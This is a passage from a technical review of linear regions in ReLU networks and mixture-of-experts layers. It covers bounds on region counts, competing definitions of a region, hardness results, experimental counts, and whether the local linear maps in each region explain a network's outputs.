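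Depth does not always increase the number of regions, though. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) proved that if a network has at least as many inputs as units, a single layer can make more regions than several equal layers with the same total number of units. For example, with a 784-pixel image as input, one layer of 20 units can make 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 regions. Two layers of ten can make at most 616,666, because when units in the first layer are off, the second layer has fewer dimensions to divide.

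### Tightening the upper bound

Since each unit is either on or off, a network with N units has at most 2^N activation patterns. For a network with two inputs and two layers of three units each, that bound is 64. Counting layer by layer gives a tighter bound. The first layer makes at most seven regions and the second cuts each of those into at most seven, so there are at most 49.

But 49 is still too high. If only one first-layer unit is on in a region, the second layer receives part of a line, and three cuts divide a line into at most four pieces. Serra and colleagues took this into account. Their bound is

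Σ C(n₁, j₁) · C(n₂, j₂) · … · C(n_L, j_L),

where the sum covers all whole numbers j_l from 0 up to the smallest of n₀, n_l and the differences n_k − j_k for the earlier layers k. One can read j_l as the number of units that are off in layer l. The remaining units limit how many dimensions get through.

| First-layer units off | Regions, at most | Dimensions that reach the second layer | Pieces per region, at most | Total |
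|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 21 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 12 |

The total is 40, which is a worst case over all first layers. For the first layer in Hinz and van de Geer's example, which never has all three units on, the same reasoning gives 3 × 7 + 3 × 4 + 1 = 34. The bound does not show that any network reaches 40. The most detailed version of the construction by Montúfar and colleagues guarantees only 14 regions here, so the gap between 14 and 40 is wide even for six units.

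Hinz and van de Geer later derived all three bounds from one framework, which counts the regions of each dimension after every layer. They also showed that the strongest bound grows more slowly with depth than Serra and colleagues had estimated.

### Six definitions of a region

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions of a linear region in the literature, no two of them equivalent. They illustrated the differences with a six-unit network that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)).

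| Definition | What counts as one region | Regions in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Activation region | All inputs with the same activation pattern | 7 |
| Proper activation region | The same, ignoring sets too thin to have any area | 5 |
| Convex region | One piece in the smallest division into convex pieces that fit together along whole edges, with one affine map each | 4 |
| Open connected region | A largest possible connected set with one affine map, without its boundary | 3 |
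| Closed connected region | The same, with its boundary | 3 |
| Affine region | All inputs that share one affine map, connected or not | 3 |

The function uses three formulas, 0, −x and −y, and each applies to one connected piece of the plane. The piece for −y has an inward corner, so covering it takes two convex pieces, which brings the number of convex pieces to four. The network has three activation patterns on that same piece, which brings the number of patterns to five. Two more patterns occur on the line y = 0, for a total of seven. One unit is on only when y is positive and another only when y is negative, so both are off along the line, and each half of the line has its own pattern.

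The last three definitions can also disagree. Over the entire real line, the ten tent maps have 1,024 pieces between 0 and 1 and an output of 0 on either side. The two flat ends are separate connected regions but belong to the same affine region, so there are 1,026 connected regions and 1,025 affine regions.

More importantly, the first two definitions depend on the network's units, while the other four depend only on the function it computes. Adding a unit with outgoing weights of zero can create new activation regions without changing any output. According to *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019), the counts are at least close for typical weights, because neighboring activation regions usually have different maps. But the counts can differ greatly if, for instance, a whole layer switches off and many activation regions merge into one linear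 region.

### The difficulty of exact counting

For one layer in general position, Zaslavsky's formula gives the exact number of activation regions. If some hyperplanes are parallel or too many meet at a point, the number is lower and can be very hard to compute. Stargalla and colleagues proved that exact counting is #P-hard under all six definitions, even for networks with one hidden layer. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No efficient method is known for such problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

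Telling whether a network has more than one region is already hard with two hidden layers, under any of the four definitions based on the function. The proof turns a logical formula into a network whose inputs stand for the formula's variables, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The network's output is 0 everywhere unless some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, in which case the output has a small bump around the corresponding corner of the unit cube. A fast test for a second region would therefore also be a fast test for satisfiability, a standard hard problem. Stargalla and colleagues showed that for deeper networks, even a very rough approximation of the number of regions is hard to compute.

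These are worst-case results, and people can still count the regions of small networks. Serra and colleagues counted them for trained digit classifiers with 22 units in two hidden layers. For larger networks, researchers usually count the regions along a line or on a two-dimensional slice of the input space.

### How many regions occur in practice

Any ReLU network can have as few as one region, since setting all its weights to zero makes the output constant. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) calculated the average number of regions along a line segment for networks with random starting weights. This average is proportional to the segment's length and to the number of units, and unlike the maximum number of regions, it doesn't grow exponentially with depth.

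Each unit adds a boundary wherever its input crosses the threshold. To add many boundaries along one line, the input must cross the threshold many times, which takes large or carefully coordinated weights. Tent maps have such weights, but random networks rarely do. Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a similar construction, a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth built from 3n + 4 units, and most of the pieces disappeared. Montúfar and colleagues had correctly pointed out that a small enough change to the weights preserves every region, but the change may have to be very small when each piece is less than a thousandth of a unit wide.

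Training left the number of linear regions far below the maximum. Hanin and Rolnick trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten-digit images, to test accuracies of 95–98%. They counted regions along lines through the origin and a training image. The count started close to the number of units, dipped slightly early in training and then recovered. The average distance from an input to the nearest boundary stayed roughly between 0.4/N and 1.5/N for a network with N units. At 200 units, that is 0.002 to 0.0075, so a network doesn't need an exponential number of regions for its regions to be narrow.

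In their other paper that year, Hanin and Rolnick extended the result from lines to whole regions. They proved that, for random weights, the average number of activation regions per unit volume in d dimensions is at most (TN)ᵈ/d!, where T is a constant that depends on the size of the gradients and the spread of the biases. In experiments, two-dimensional slices of MNIST's input space contained about N²/2 regions at the start of training, and this number changed little over 20 passes through the data.

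One network they tested, with three layers of 20 units, would therefore have about 1,800 regions on such a slice. A single layer of 60 units has at most 1,831. With the right weights, the three-layer network could have at least 2,110,000, according to Montúfar and colleagues' bound. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the average stays low during training, because gradients can grow and biases can bunch together, so the evidence for trained networks is experimental.

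Even so, the number of regions is small only compared with the maximum. In the full 784-dimensional input space of MNIST, a single layer of 60 units in general position has 2⁶⁰ regions, or about 10¹⁸. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so the count consists almost entirely of regions that contain none of them.

### Counting near the data

Slices through real images avoid some of that empty space. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (Muthivhi and van Zyl, 2026) used a plane through three images from different classes to compare seven training methods. Three used labels, and the other four were self-supervised, meaning they learned from unlabeled images, mainly by giving similar representations to altered copies of the same image. All seven trained the same encoder on each dataset. The second dataset, FashionMNIST, has pictures of clothing.

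| Method | Uses labels? | MNIST accuracy | MNIST regions | FashionMNIST accuracy | FashionMNIST regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | yes | 88.0% | 12,817 | 80.1% | 78,178 |
| SupCon | yes | 85.6% | 11,349 | 80.7% | 40,988 |
| Triplet loss | yes | 85.3% | 7,365 | 82.0% | 41,413 |
| SimCLR | no | 83.5% | 4,297 | 75.7% | 8,080 |
| SimSiam | no | 79.2% | 3,653 | 75.2% | 10,731 |
| BYOL | no | 67.7% | 3,730 | 76.4% | 20,946 |
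| MoCo | no | 66.4% | 8,731 | 70.9% | 35,996 |

The table gives only weak support for Muthivhi and van Zyl's conclusion that measurements of regions can be reliable indicators of how good a representation is. The methods that use labels tend to have both more regions and higher accuracy. The rank correlation between the two is about 0.6 on each dataset, but with only seven methods this could easily be chance. MoCo is a clear exception, with twice as many regions as SimCLR on MNIST and more than four times as many on FashionMNIST, but lower accuracy on both.

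The count was more useful for following one network through training. Self-supervised training can collapse, where the network gives nearly the same representation to every image. Muthivhi and van Zyl provoked a collapse by removing a component that SimSiam needs. After about 150 steps, about 5% of the original regions remained. The spread of the representations, which is usually monitored for signs of collapse, began to fall gradually only around step 400. This was a single simulated failure, but it suggests that a sudden loss of regions can give early warning of collapse.

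Another way to test whether regions matter is to create more of them. In *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, Wei, Qi and Shen (2026) added a penalty, strong at first and then gradually weakened, that pushes each unit's input z towards zero on the training data. Within the region around a data point, the distance to a unit's boundary is |z| divided by the length of z's gradient. If z is 0.6 and its gradient has length 3, the boundary is 0.2 away, and halving z alone brings it to 0.1. But the network can also reduce the penalty by halving all of the unit's weights and its bias, which halves both z and its gradient and leaves the boundary where it was. The penalty therefore need not create regions, but an experiment showed that it does.

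The penalty raised the region count for both types of network that Wei and colleagues tried on small two-dimensional datasets, where they could count every region in a square. The networks also learned faster. Exact counting was impractical on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The penalty improved accuracy there early in training, but final accuracy was about the same as without it, or slightly higher.

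One of the ImageNet models was a vision transformer with smooth activation functions, so it had no linear regions. It showed the same early improvement, so keeping the units' inputs small may help training for some other reason. Wei and colleagues did not attribute that model's improvement to linear regions.

### What a count can support

Region counts are most reliable for comparing what architectures can compute. One layer needs at least 1,023 units to reproduce exactly the 1,024 pieces of ten composed tent maps, while ten layers need only 20 units in total. As Hinz and van de Geer note, an upper bound can prove that a network is too small to represent a given piecewise linear function. A lower bound proves only that some choice of weights reaches that many regions, and the experiments on MNIST give little reason to expect that training will find such weights.

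A count is much less informative about how complicated the learned function is. In a network with one hidden layer in general position, the number of activation regions over the whole input space is Φ(n, d) whatever the weights are, so training on any task leaves it unchanged. Counting also treats all boundaries equally. Multiplying all the outgoing weights of a 20-unit layer by a millionth makes its output almost constant but doesn't change the number of pieces.

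Hanin and Rolnick found that networks trained on random data, which has no real pattern to learn, kept roughly the number of regions they started with, as did networks trained on real data. A count that is similar in both cases can't show whether a network has learned a pattern that generalizes to new data or has only memorized its training examples. Serra and colleagues did find some relationship between region counts and accuracy among their 22-unit digit classifiers, as long as no layer was very narrow. A network with a very narrow layer could have many regions and still perform badly. They suggest using counts to compare similar networks, which is a more modest use than predicting generalization.

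A smaller count also does not make a network easier to read. The ten tent maps, when composed, have 1,024 pieces, but "fold the interval in half ten times" describes them all. A single layer of 20 random units has at most 21 pieces on a line, but to describe it a person would have to list the breakpoints and slopes one by one. In higher dimensions, even one piece can be a lot to read. A digit classifier with a single region is an affine map from 784 pixels to ten scores, which leaves 7,850 numbers to interpret.

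## How many regions a mixture of experts can have

In a mixture of experts, the router's choices cut the input space into cells, and the units of the chosen experts can cut each cell further. Su, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth*, multiplied the number of cells by the number of pieces within each and concluded that running several experts at once makes a layer far more expressive. This product can be much larger than the actual number of regions.

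### The router's cells

Suppose each expert's score is an affine function of the input, and the router picks only the top expert (k = 1). An expert runs wherever its score exceeds each of the other N − 1 scores. Each comparison limits the expert to one side of a hyperplane, so the region where it runs is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. There are at most N such regions, and there may be fewer because some experts may never have the highest score. For example, if three experts have scores x, −x and 0 for a one-dimensional input x, the third never has the highest score except in a three-way tie at x = 0.

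When k > 1, each coalition of k experts has its own convex cell. Su and colleagues prove that the router selects a coalition exactly where each of its k members scores higher than each of the N − k experts outside it. Checking this requires k(N − k) comparisons, or 348 for six experts out of 64.

One expert belongs to many coalitions, and its territory is the union of their cells, which need not be convex. For example, take three experts with k = 2 and a single input x:

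| Input | Score of A (always 0) | Score of B (x + 1) | Score of C (1 − x) | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = −2 | 0 | −1 | 3 | A and C |
| x = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | B and C |
| x = 2 | 0 | 3 | −1 | A and B |

Expert A's territory is everything below −1 and everything above 1, so it runs at −2 and at 2 but not halfway between them. Su and colleagues give a similar example in the plane. If the weight vectors of three experts point 120 degrees apart, each coalition's cell is a 120-degree wedge and each expert's territory is a 240-degree wedge, which is connected but not convex.

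### Describing an expert by a single rule

With k = 1, a list of conditions that must all hold describes where an expert runs. With k > 1, the description may need an "or", as it does for A. A's score is the same for every input, and A runs at each end only because another expert scores low there. Someone who collected the inputs that A processed would find two separate groups and might wrongly conclude that A detects two unrelated things. In a layer that runs six of 64 experts, an expert runs whenever it beats at least 58 of the other 63, whichever 58 they are.

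A non-convex territory can still have a short description, such as "x is far from 0". Real hidden states also fill only part of the space, so the gap in an expert's territory may contain no data. A single rule may therefore describe an expert's territory when k > 1, but the geometry doesn't guarantee it. Coalitions' territories have simpler shapes, but there are far more of them. Each of the 64 experts belongs to 7,028,847 possible coalitions of six.

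The cells have flat boundaries only if the router compares affine scores. If it passes the scores through a sigmoid and then adds a load-balancing bias, the boundaries are curved, and even the cell for a given set of experts may not be convex.

### Multiplying coalitions by regions

Su and colleagues' bound applies to experts with one hidden layer of H ReLU units each. The argument has three steps:

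1. The router can choose at most C(N, k) coalitions, so it makes at most that many cells.
2. Inside a cell, only k experts run, so only kH units can add boundaries.
3. By Zaslavsky's count, kH hyperplanes in d dimensions make at most Φ(kH, d) regions, and a convex cell can't contain more pieces than the whole space does.

The layer therefore has at most C(N, k) · Φ(kH, d) regions. Su and colleagues compared three layers that each run 20 units on a five-dimensional input:

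| Layer | Units that run | Units stored | Bound on regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 20 units | 20 | 20 | 21,700 |
| 16 experts of 20 units, k = 1 | 20 | 320 | 347,200 |
| 16 experts of 5 units, k = 4 | 20 | 80 | 39,494,000 |

The comparison leaves out the router's computation. With 16 experts and five inputs, the router needs 80 multiplications, while the first layer of the chosen experts needs 100. The comparison also leaves out memory. A dense layer that stored 80 units could have 25,706,997 regions, although running it would take four times as much computation.

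Su and colleagues also claim a matching lower bound, which would mean that some choice of weights comes close to the maximum. The calculations below check that claim and are not from their paper.

The bound counts some boundaries more than once. In the three-expert example with one unit per expert, the bound is 3 × 3 = 9 pieces. But the line has only two router boundaries and at most three unit boundaries, so it has at most six pieces. The bound counts each unit's boundary in both coalitions that include its expert, although the boundary is a single point in only one cell.

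The same thing happens in five dimensions, where five hyperplanes meet at a point. If we count each such point only once, and only if its hyperplanes belong to at most four experts, the maximum for the k = 4 layer falls from 39,494,000 to 21,666,736, which is below the maximum for the dense layer with 80 units.

This objection no longer applies if the input has more dimensions than the layer has units, but the advantage over a dense layer is then small, because each extra dense unit doubles the number of regions. The 74,974,368 possible combinations of six experts out of 64 multiply the number of regions by less than 2²⁷, so a dense layer could match them by adding 27 units.

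### How many coalitions can occur

The lower bound also requires every coalition to occur for some input. When the input is one-dimensional, each expert's score plots as a straight line, and any two of these lines cross at most once. With 64 experts, there are at most 2,016 crossings and 2,017 orderings of the scores, so at most 0.003% of the 74,974,368 coalitions can occur. The same limit holds along any straight line through an input space of any dimension.

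Alon, Defant and colleagues (2023), in *Ordering Candidates via Vantage Points*, cite a formula for the number of ways to rank n points by their distance from a movable point in d dimensions. The maximum is

s(n, n) + s(n, n − 1) + … + s(n, n − d),

where s(n, r) is the number of ways to arrange n items in r cycles. The same maximum holds for affine scores. In a plane, 64 experts have at most 1,991,473 orderings, so at least 97% of the coalitions can't occur. In three dimensions, the formula allows 1.28 billion orderings and no longer rules anything out.

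Three dimensions still aren't enough, for a different reason. Suppose four experts have no biases and their weight vectors are the corners A, B, C and D of a square, in that order. Then A + C = B + D, so the scores of A and C always have the same sum as those of B and D. A and C can therefore never both outscore B and D, so a router with k = 2 can't choose A and C together. In higher dimensions, the weight vectors can avoid such restrictions.

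A theorem in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) implies that, with more than 3k experts, every coalition of k experts can occur only if the input has at least 2k dimensions, or 2k − 1 if the scores have biases. For six experts out of 64, that means at least 12 dimensions, or 11 with biases. Su and colleagues' example with k = 4 needs at least seven dimensions, but its input has five. Their lemma that every coalition can occur doesn't include a minimum dimension.

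These dimensions are also sufficient. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) describes a construction in which each expert gets a different number t and has weights t, t², t³, …, t²ᵏ. The input supplies the coefficients of a polynomial, and each expert's score is the value of that polynomial at its t. For example, the coefficients of −(t − 2)²(t − 5)² select the experts at t = 2 and t = 5, because this polynomial is zero at those two numbers and negative everywhere else. The constant term can be left out because it changes every score equally.

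Language models have thousands of dimensions, so dimension alone doesn't prevent any coalition from occurring. But the scores in such a construction can be extremely close together. For 64 experts and k = 6, Bangachev and colleagues guarantee a margin of only about 3 × 10⁻²⁶ for a similar construction in 13 dimensions, with all vectors scaled to length 1. They also prove that a margin near the best possible, roughly 1/(2√k), or 0.2 for k = 6, requires a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k).

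Training may need more dimensions than the minimum. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, studied search systems, which choose documents for a query the way a router chooses experts for a token. They used gradient descent to adjust the vectors directly so that every pair of documents was the top two for some query. Four dimensions are enough in principle, but their method needed more than 18 for 100 documents. The loss function accounts for part of the gap, since Bangachev and colleagues used a different one and succeeded with far fewer dimensions.

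### Data on low-dimensional surfaces

Real data often lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. Su and colleagues mention estimates of 10 to 20 dimensions, compared with an input dimension such as 4,096. They claim that a mixture keeps its factor of C(N, k) on such a surface, while a dense layer loses most of its regions. For random router weights, their estimate of the average number of regions that meet a surface of dimension m is proportional to

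C(N, k) · (share of the sphere) · (kH)ᵐ.

The middle factor is the share of all directions from the origin in which the surface has a point.

That share is zero for any smooth surface with at least two dimensions fewer than the input. For example, a curve in three-dimensional space, seen from the origin, traces a curve on the sphere of directions, and a curve has no area. The theorem behind the claim assumes that the share is positive, so it does not apply to the low-dimensional surfaces it is supposed to describe.

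The error can be large on a straight segment. With 64 experts of 100 units each, the segment crosses at most 2,016 router boundaries and 6,400 unit boundaries, which divide it into at most 8,417 pieces. Without its middle factor, the formula would give about 45 billion for six active experts. The claim could still be partly right for data with more dimensions, since all the coalitions of six can occur on an 11-dimensional flat surface.

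Su and colleagues acknowledge one limit. If the inputs cluster far from the origin, they all lie in nearly the same direction, and a router without biases sends them to few coalitions. In five dimensions, doubling the cluster's distance from the origin cuts the share of directions it covers by a factor of about 16. Su and colleagues argue that shared experts solve this problem. A shared expert may help training, but it doesn't move the router's input vectors.

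### Curves inside cells and jumps between them

The layer may not be affine inside each cell, even where the count of cells is correct. In the three-expert example, experts B and C run when x is between −1 and 1, and their scores differ by 2x. With softmax weights, B's weight is σ(2x), so if B always outputs 1 and C always outputs 0, the layer outputs σ(2x), which is not affine even though both experts are constant.

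Su and colleagues correctly point out that the softmax doesn't move the boundaries between cells, because it preserves the order of the scores. But in their proof of the lower bound, they add up the experts' outputs without the softmax weights. For a layer with those weights, their formula bounds the number of combinations of a coalition and an activation pattern, not the number of linear regions.

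SwiGLU experts have no linear pieces, so the only exact pieces in a layer built from them are the router's cells. Within each cell, the output is nonlinear even when the router selects a single expert (k = 1) and gives it a weight of 1.

The output can also jump at a cell boundary. An ordinary ReLU network has no jumps, because a unit's gate switches where the signal it multiplies is zero. A router switches between two experts where their scores are equal, but their outputs there can differ. The tied experts have the same softmax weight, so the jump is that weight times the difference between their outputs.

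At x = 1 in the example, A replaces C while B keeps running. The tied scores are 0 and B's score is 2, so whichever of A and C is running gets a weight of 1/(1 + e²), or 0.12. If A outputs 5 and C outputs −5, the layer's output jumps by 1.2. With k = 1 and a weight of 1, it would jump by 10. The jump can't be detected from the slopes on either side of the wall.

### The gain from more, smaller experts

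In *The power of fine-grained experts*, Boix-Adsera and Rigollet (2025) proved an advantage for larger coalitions without counting linear regions. They compared layers that run the same number of parameters but have different numbers of possible coalitions. If one layer has sufficiently fewer possible coalitions than a second, the second can compute some function that the first can't approximate without a mean squared error above a fixed fraction of the function's mean squared size.

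The proof assumes that the input dimension is at least a constant times k(log N)², which avoids the gap in Su and colleagues' lower bound. Random router weights then divide the space fairly evenly, with at least a ninth of all coalitions each receiving at least half the average share of inputs.

The advantage comes from reusing experts. Boix-Adsera and Rigollet imagine questions on three topics in three languages, where each expert has room for one topic, one language, or one combination of the two. A network that runs one expert at a time needs nine experts, one for each combination, while a network that runs two at a time needs six, three for topics and three for languages. If one of the languages is French, its expert belongs to three useful pairs, one for each topic, but a person could still describe it in one word.

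A layer of DeepSeek-V3 has about 4 × 10¹⁴ possible coalitions. Boix-Adsera and Rigollet use the theorem to suggest that a layer running one expert at a time might need around 10¹⁴ experts to approximate this layer with the same amount of computation. This estimate is rough because they didn't calculate the theorem's constants. For ReLU experts, the proof also requires fewer active units than input dimensions, and it weights the chosen experts equally instead of by softmax.

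They tested the idea by training mixtures to imitate a random mixture that ran 8 of its 16 experts. Even with up to 16 times as many total parameters, the trained mixtures failed unless they ran at least eight experts. Because the target itself ran many experts at once, the test confirms that such functions are hard to imitate with mixtures that run fewer, but it doesn't show that language requires running many.

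### Depth and compositional tasks

Stacking layers can multiply the number of pieces, even if each layer runs only one expert per input. Wang and E (2025) proved in *On the Expressive Power of Mixture-of-Experts for Structured Complex Tasks* that 2L layers with N experts each can approximate a function with Nᴸ pieces if the task is compositional. Compositional here means that the input has L separate parts, each part falls into one of N types, and a separate subfunction handles each type.

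In their example, one part of the input determines whether a problem is about geometry, algebra or analysis, and the other part determines whether it is in English, French or German. Four layers of three experts can handle all nine combinations with six subfunctions. If the input had ten parts, each with eight possible types, 20 layers could handle more than a billion combinations with 80 subfunctions. A person would need to understand the 80 subfunctions and how they combine, rather than a billion separate pieces.

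Each part takes two layers because the router is linear and can separate types only along flat boundaries. If the true boundaries are curved, an earlier layer has to transform the input first. Wang and E note that a nonlinear router could handle curved boundaries without that earlier layer, which would halve the depth.

They also trained small networks on a function with nine square pieces. One network had two layers of three experts, and the other had a single layer of six:

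| Units per expert | Test error, two layers of three | Test error, one layer of six |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.000083 | 0.000080 |
| 32 | 0.000014 | 0.000022 |
| 64 | 0.0000047 | 0.000027 |
| 128 | 0.0000026 | 0.000046 |

Wang and E attribute the single layer's plateau to its limited expressive power. Limited expressive power can't explain why the layer's error doubled between 32 and 128 units, because wider experts can compute everything that narrower ones can. So at least part of the difference must come from how well the networks trained, which the theorem doesn't cover.

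## Whether the linear map inside a region explains an output

Inside one region, a ReLU network is a single affine map with a coefficient for each input feature, which people can read as they would in linear regression. The map is exact and easy to compute, but it may not fully explain an output because it holds only in its own region. In a large network, that region may contain just one of the inputs anyone cares about.

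### Reading the coefficients

Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

f(x₁, x₂) = relu(x₁ + x₂) − 2·relu(x₁ − x₂).

At (2, 1) both gates are open, so f = (x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ − x₂) = −x₁ + 3x₂, and the output is 1. At (1, 2) the second gate is shut, so f = x₁ + x₂, and the output is 3. The two gates divide the plane into four regions:

| Open gates | Where | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Both | x₁ + x₂ > 0 and x₁ > x₂ | −x₁ + 3x₂ |
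| First only | x₁ + x₂ > 0 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | x₁ + x₂ |
| Second only | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ > x₂ | −2x₁ + 2x₂ |
| Neither | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | 0 |

A small increase in x₁ lowers the output at (2, 1) and raises it at (1, 2). The effect changes sign across the line x₁ = x₂, so the explanation "x₁ lowers the output" holds in the region containing (2, 1) but not in the neighboring region.

Matrix multiplication gives the map for a network of any size. If D₁ is a matrix with the first layer's gates on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and D₂ is the same for the second layer, then the map's coefficients for a network with two hidden layers are W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁. The biases add a constant. In the example, the first layer's weights are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the output weights are 1 and −2. With both gates open, the product is (−1, 3). Shutting the second gate removes the second row, leaving (1, 1).

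Exact coefficients can still wrongly predict the effect of removing an input. At (2, 1), according to the map −x₁ + 3x₂, setting x₁ to 0 would raise the output from 1 to 3. The real output at (0, 1) is still 1, because the second gate shuts when x₁ falls to 1.

### Tests on small networks

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) turned this calculation into a method called OpenBox. OpenBox records the activation pattern of every training input and computes one linear classifier per pattern. It can also show why an input is in its region, because each boundary is a linear inequality whose coefficients can be drawn as an image, like the classifier's.

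They tested it on pairs of clothing types from FashionMNIST, using networks with only ten hidden units. Such a network has 1,024 possible patterns, but the training images produced 78 for boots and bags and 23 for coats and pullovers. For about half of the sampled test images, the most similar other image had exactly the same coefficients. That share should be smaller in larger networks, since Hanin and Rolnick found that the distance to the nearest boundary is roughly inversely proportional to the number of units.

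To show that the coefficients matter, Chu and colleagues blanked out the pixels with the largest ones. This changed predictions more than blanking out the pixels chosen by LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to a network's outputs on altered copies of an input.

The coefficients for coats and pullovers were cluttered. Chu and colleagues trained a second network whose weights had to be non-negative and mostly zero. Its coefficients highlighted collars and shoulders, and its test accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 86.8% for the unconstrained network. The researchers judged the clarity of the coefficient images themselves and did not test it on other people.

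The constrained network also used the same linear classifier for almost all of its training data, since one region held 7,874 of the 8,000 images of coats and pullovers. Chu and colleagues describe this as "divide and conquer", in which the network sets aside a few awkward images so that one linear classifier can separate the rest. But that classifier was right on 89.4% of the region's images, so by itself it would get at least 88.0% of all the training images right, compared with 84.7% for ordinary logistic regression. Most of the network's advantage therefore came from a better linear classifier, which would have helped without any division into regions.

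### From single regions to groups of regions

Two later proposals tried to group the regions. In 2020, Sudjianto and colleagues built a toolkit for plotting the local linear models of a trained ReLU network and merging them to simplify the network. In 2022, Black and colleagues proposed the "polytope lens", named after the geometric term for a region with flat sides. They suggested describing a network by groups of neighboring polytopes instead of the usual neurons or directions in its hidden states, because the same direction can have different effects in different regions.

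Some researchers still interpret the exact map for each input, including Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026) in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*. Cheng, Na and Li (2026) object in *REALM* that a trained network may have a nearly unique activation pattern for each input, which would make the explanations too local to compare with one another.

REALM merges regions to build a simpler model. It first trains a student network with one wide hidden layer to imitate a deep network. It then groups inputs whose activation patterns in the student are similar, and fits one linear model to each group, or regime. A separate linear classifier, the explanatory gate, learns to predict the regime from the input, so its coefficients indicate why an input belongs to that regime.

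| Task | Single linear model | REALM | Deep teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly bike rentals (error, lower is better) | 203.5 | 142.3 | 89.5 |
| California house prices (error, lower is better) | 0.830 | 0.608 | 0.515 |
| Forest cover type (AUC, higher is better) | 0.937 | 0.963 | 0.995 |

REALM beat a single linear model on all three tasks, but its error was 59% higher than the teacher model's on bike rentals and 18% higher on house prices. The gap was small on image datasets, but the linear models there used features from a trained convolutional network, so a person can't interpret the coefficients until those features have been explained too.

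Merging also didn't always produce a short description. The house-price model has 150 regimes with eight inputs each, or 1,350 numbers including the constants. Its explanatory gate predicted the regimes with an AUC of only 0.738, compared with at least 0.97 on the other five datasets. For bike rentals, ten regimes worked best among the settings tried, and adding more made the predictions worse. More regimes can fit a curved function more closely, but each linear model then has less data to learn from.

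Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the regimes alone accounted for REALM's performance. When they replaced each linear model with a constant, such as the regime's average, performance fell on all six datasets, so the coefficients contributed something. But REALM fits its linear models mainly to the correct answers in the data, not to the teacher's outputs. The coefficients describe REALM exactly, but REALM can't be an exact account of the teacher, because its error on bike rentals is 59% higher than the teacher's.

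### Mixtures of linear experts

A more direct approach is to build the model from linear pieces. In the interpretable mixture of experts that Ismail and colleagues introduced in 2022, an assignment module sends each input to one expert, and the experts can be linear models. When they are, the chosen expert's coefficients show exactly how the model computed its prediction. Across 15 tabular and time-series datasets, this design was more accurate than single interpretable models and comparable to standard deep networks.

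Ismail and colleagues also tested their model's explanations with people, which is rare in this literature. Participants predicted the model's behavior better with its own explanations than with those from common after-the-fact methods. This is the most relevant kind of evidence for the coefficients, because an explanation can look sensible without helping anyone predict what the model will do. However, the model was designed to have a few linear experts, and someone reading the linear map in one of a large network's thousands of regions might not benefit at all.

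An opaque assignment module can undo the advantage of readable experts. If every expert is a constant, such as "approve" or "reject", the experts are easy to read, but the assignment module alone determines the output. When that module is a deep network, the experts don't explain why an input was approved or rejected. Cheng and colleagues raise this problem about mixtures that train the router and the experts together. Ismail and colleagues' design also has a version with an interpretable assignment module, but according to Cheng and colleagues, such constraints often reduce accuracy.

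### Gates with flat boundaries

In a deep ReLU network, later gates depend on signals that earlier gates have already altered, which makes it hard to describe when they open. Lorik, Ramaswamy and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, separated the gates from the signals. Their deep linearly gated network has two parallel paths:

g_l = W_l g_{l−1}  (gating path)

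h_l = 1[g_l ≥ 0] ⊗ (U_l h_{l−1})  (signal path)

Both paths start from the input x. The gating path has no activation functions, so every g is a linear function of x, and every gate, however deep in the network, switches at a flat boundary in the input space.

Lorik and colleagues treat the network as a mixture with one tiny expert for each route through it. A route passes through one hidden unit per layer and contributes to the output only if all its gates are open. With four hidden layers, four linear conditions determine when a route is active. This isn't true of a ReLU network, where a route in one of their examples is active when the input is between 0.5 and 1.5 and again between 2.5 and 3.5.

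They compared the designs on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, using a simple convolutional network:

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 96.3% | 72.17% |
| Linearly gated | 85.3% | 73.2% |
| Linearly gated, constant on each region | 84.9% | 72.2% |
| Linear, no gates | 42.3% | 40.79% |

The simpler gates cost nothing here, although with a stronger architecture, ResNet, they did slightly worse than ReLU.

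The result in the third row is a problem for explaining outputs by reading coefficients. Lorik and colleagues fed the signal path a fixed vector instead of the image, so the image could affect the output only by opening and shutting gates. Every coefficient within a region was therefore zero, yet the network was only one percentage point less accurate. Nearly all of what it had learned about the images was in the choice of region. Switching REALM to constants had the opposite result, probably because it had far fewer regimes.

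A network can be hard to explain even when each route through it is simple. A network with four hidden layers of 16 units has 65,536 routes. If half the gates in each layer are open, 4,096 of those routes contribute to a single output. A person could describe any one of them with four inequalities and still not know why their contributions add up to that output.

A network with flat boundaries also lacks the extra regions that depth can create, though Hanin and Rolnick's experiments give little reason to expect training to produce those regions.

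### Recurrent networks with a few ReLUs

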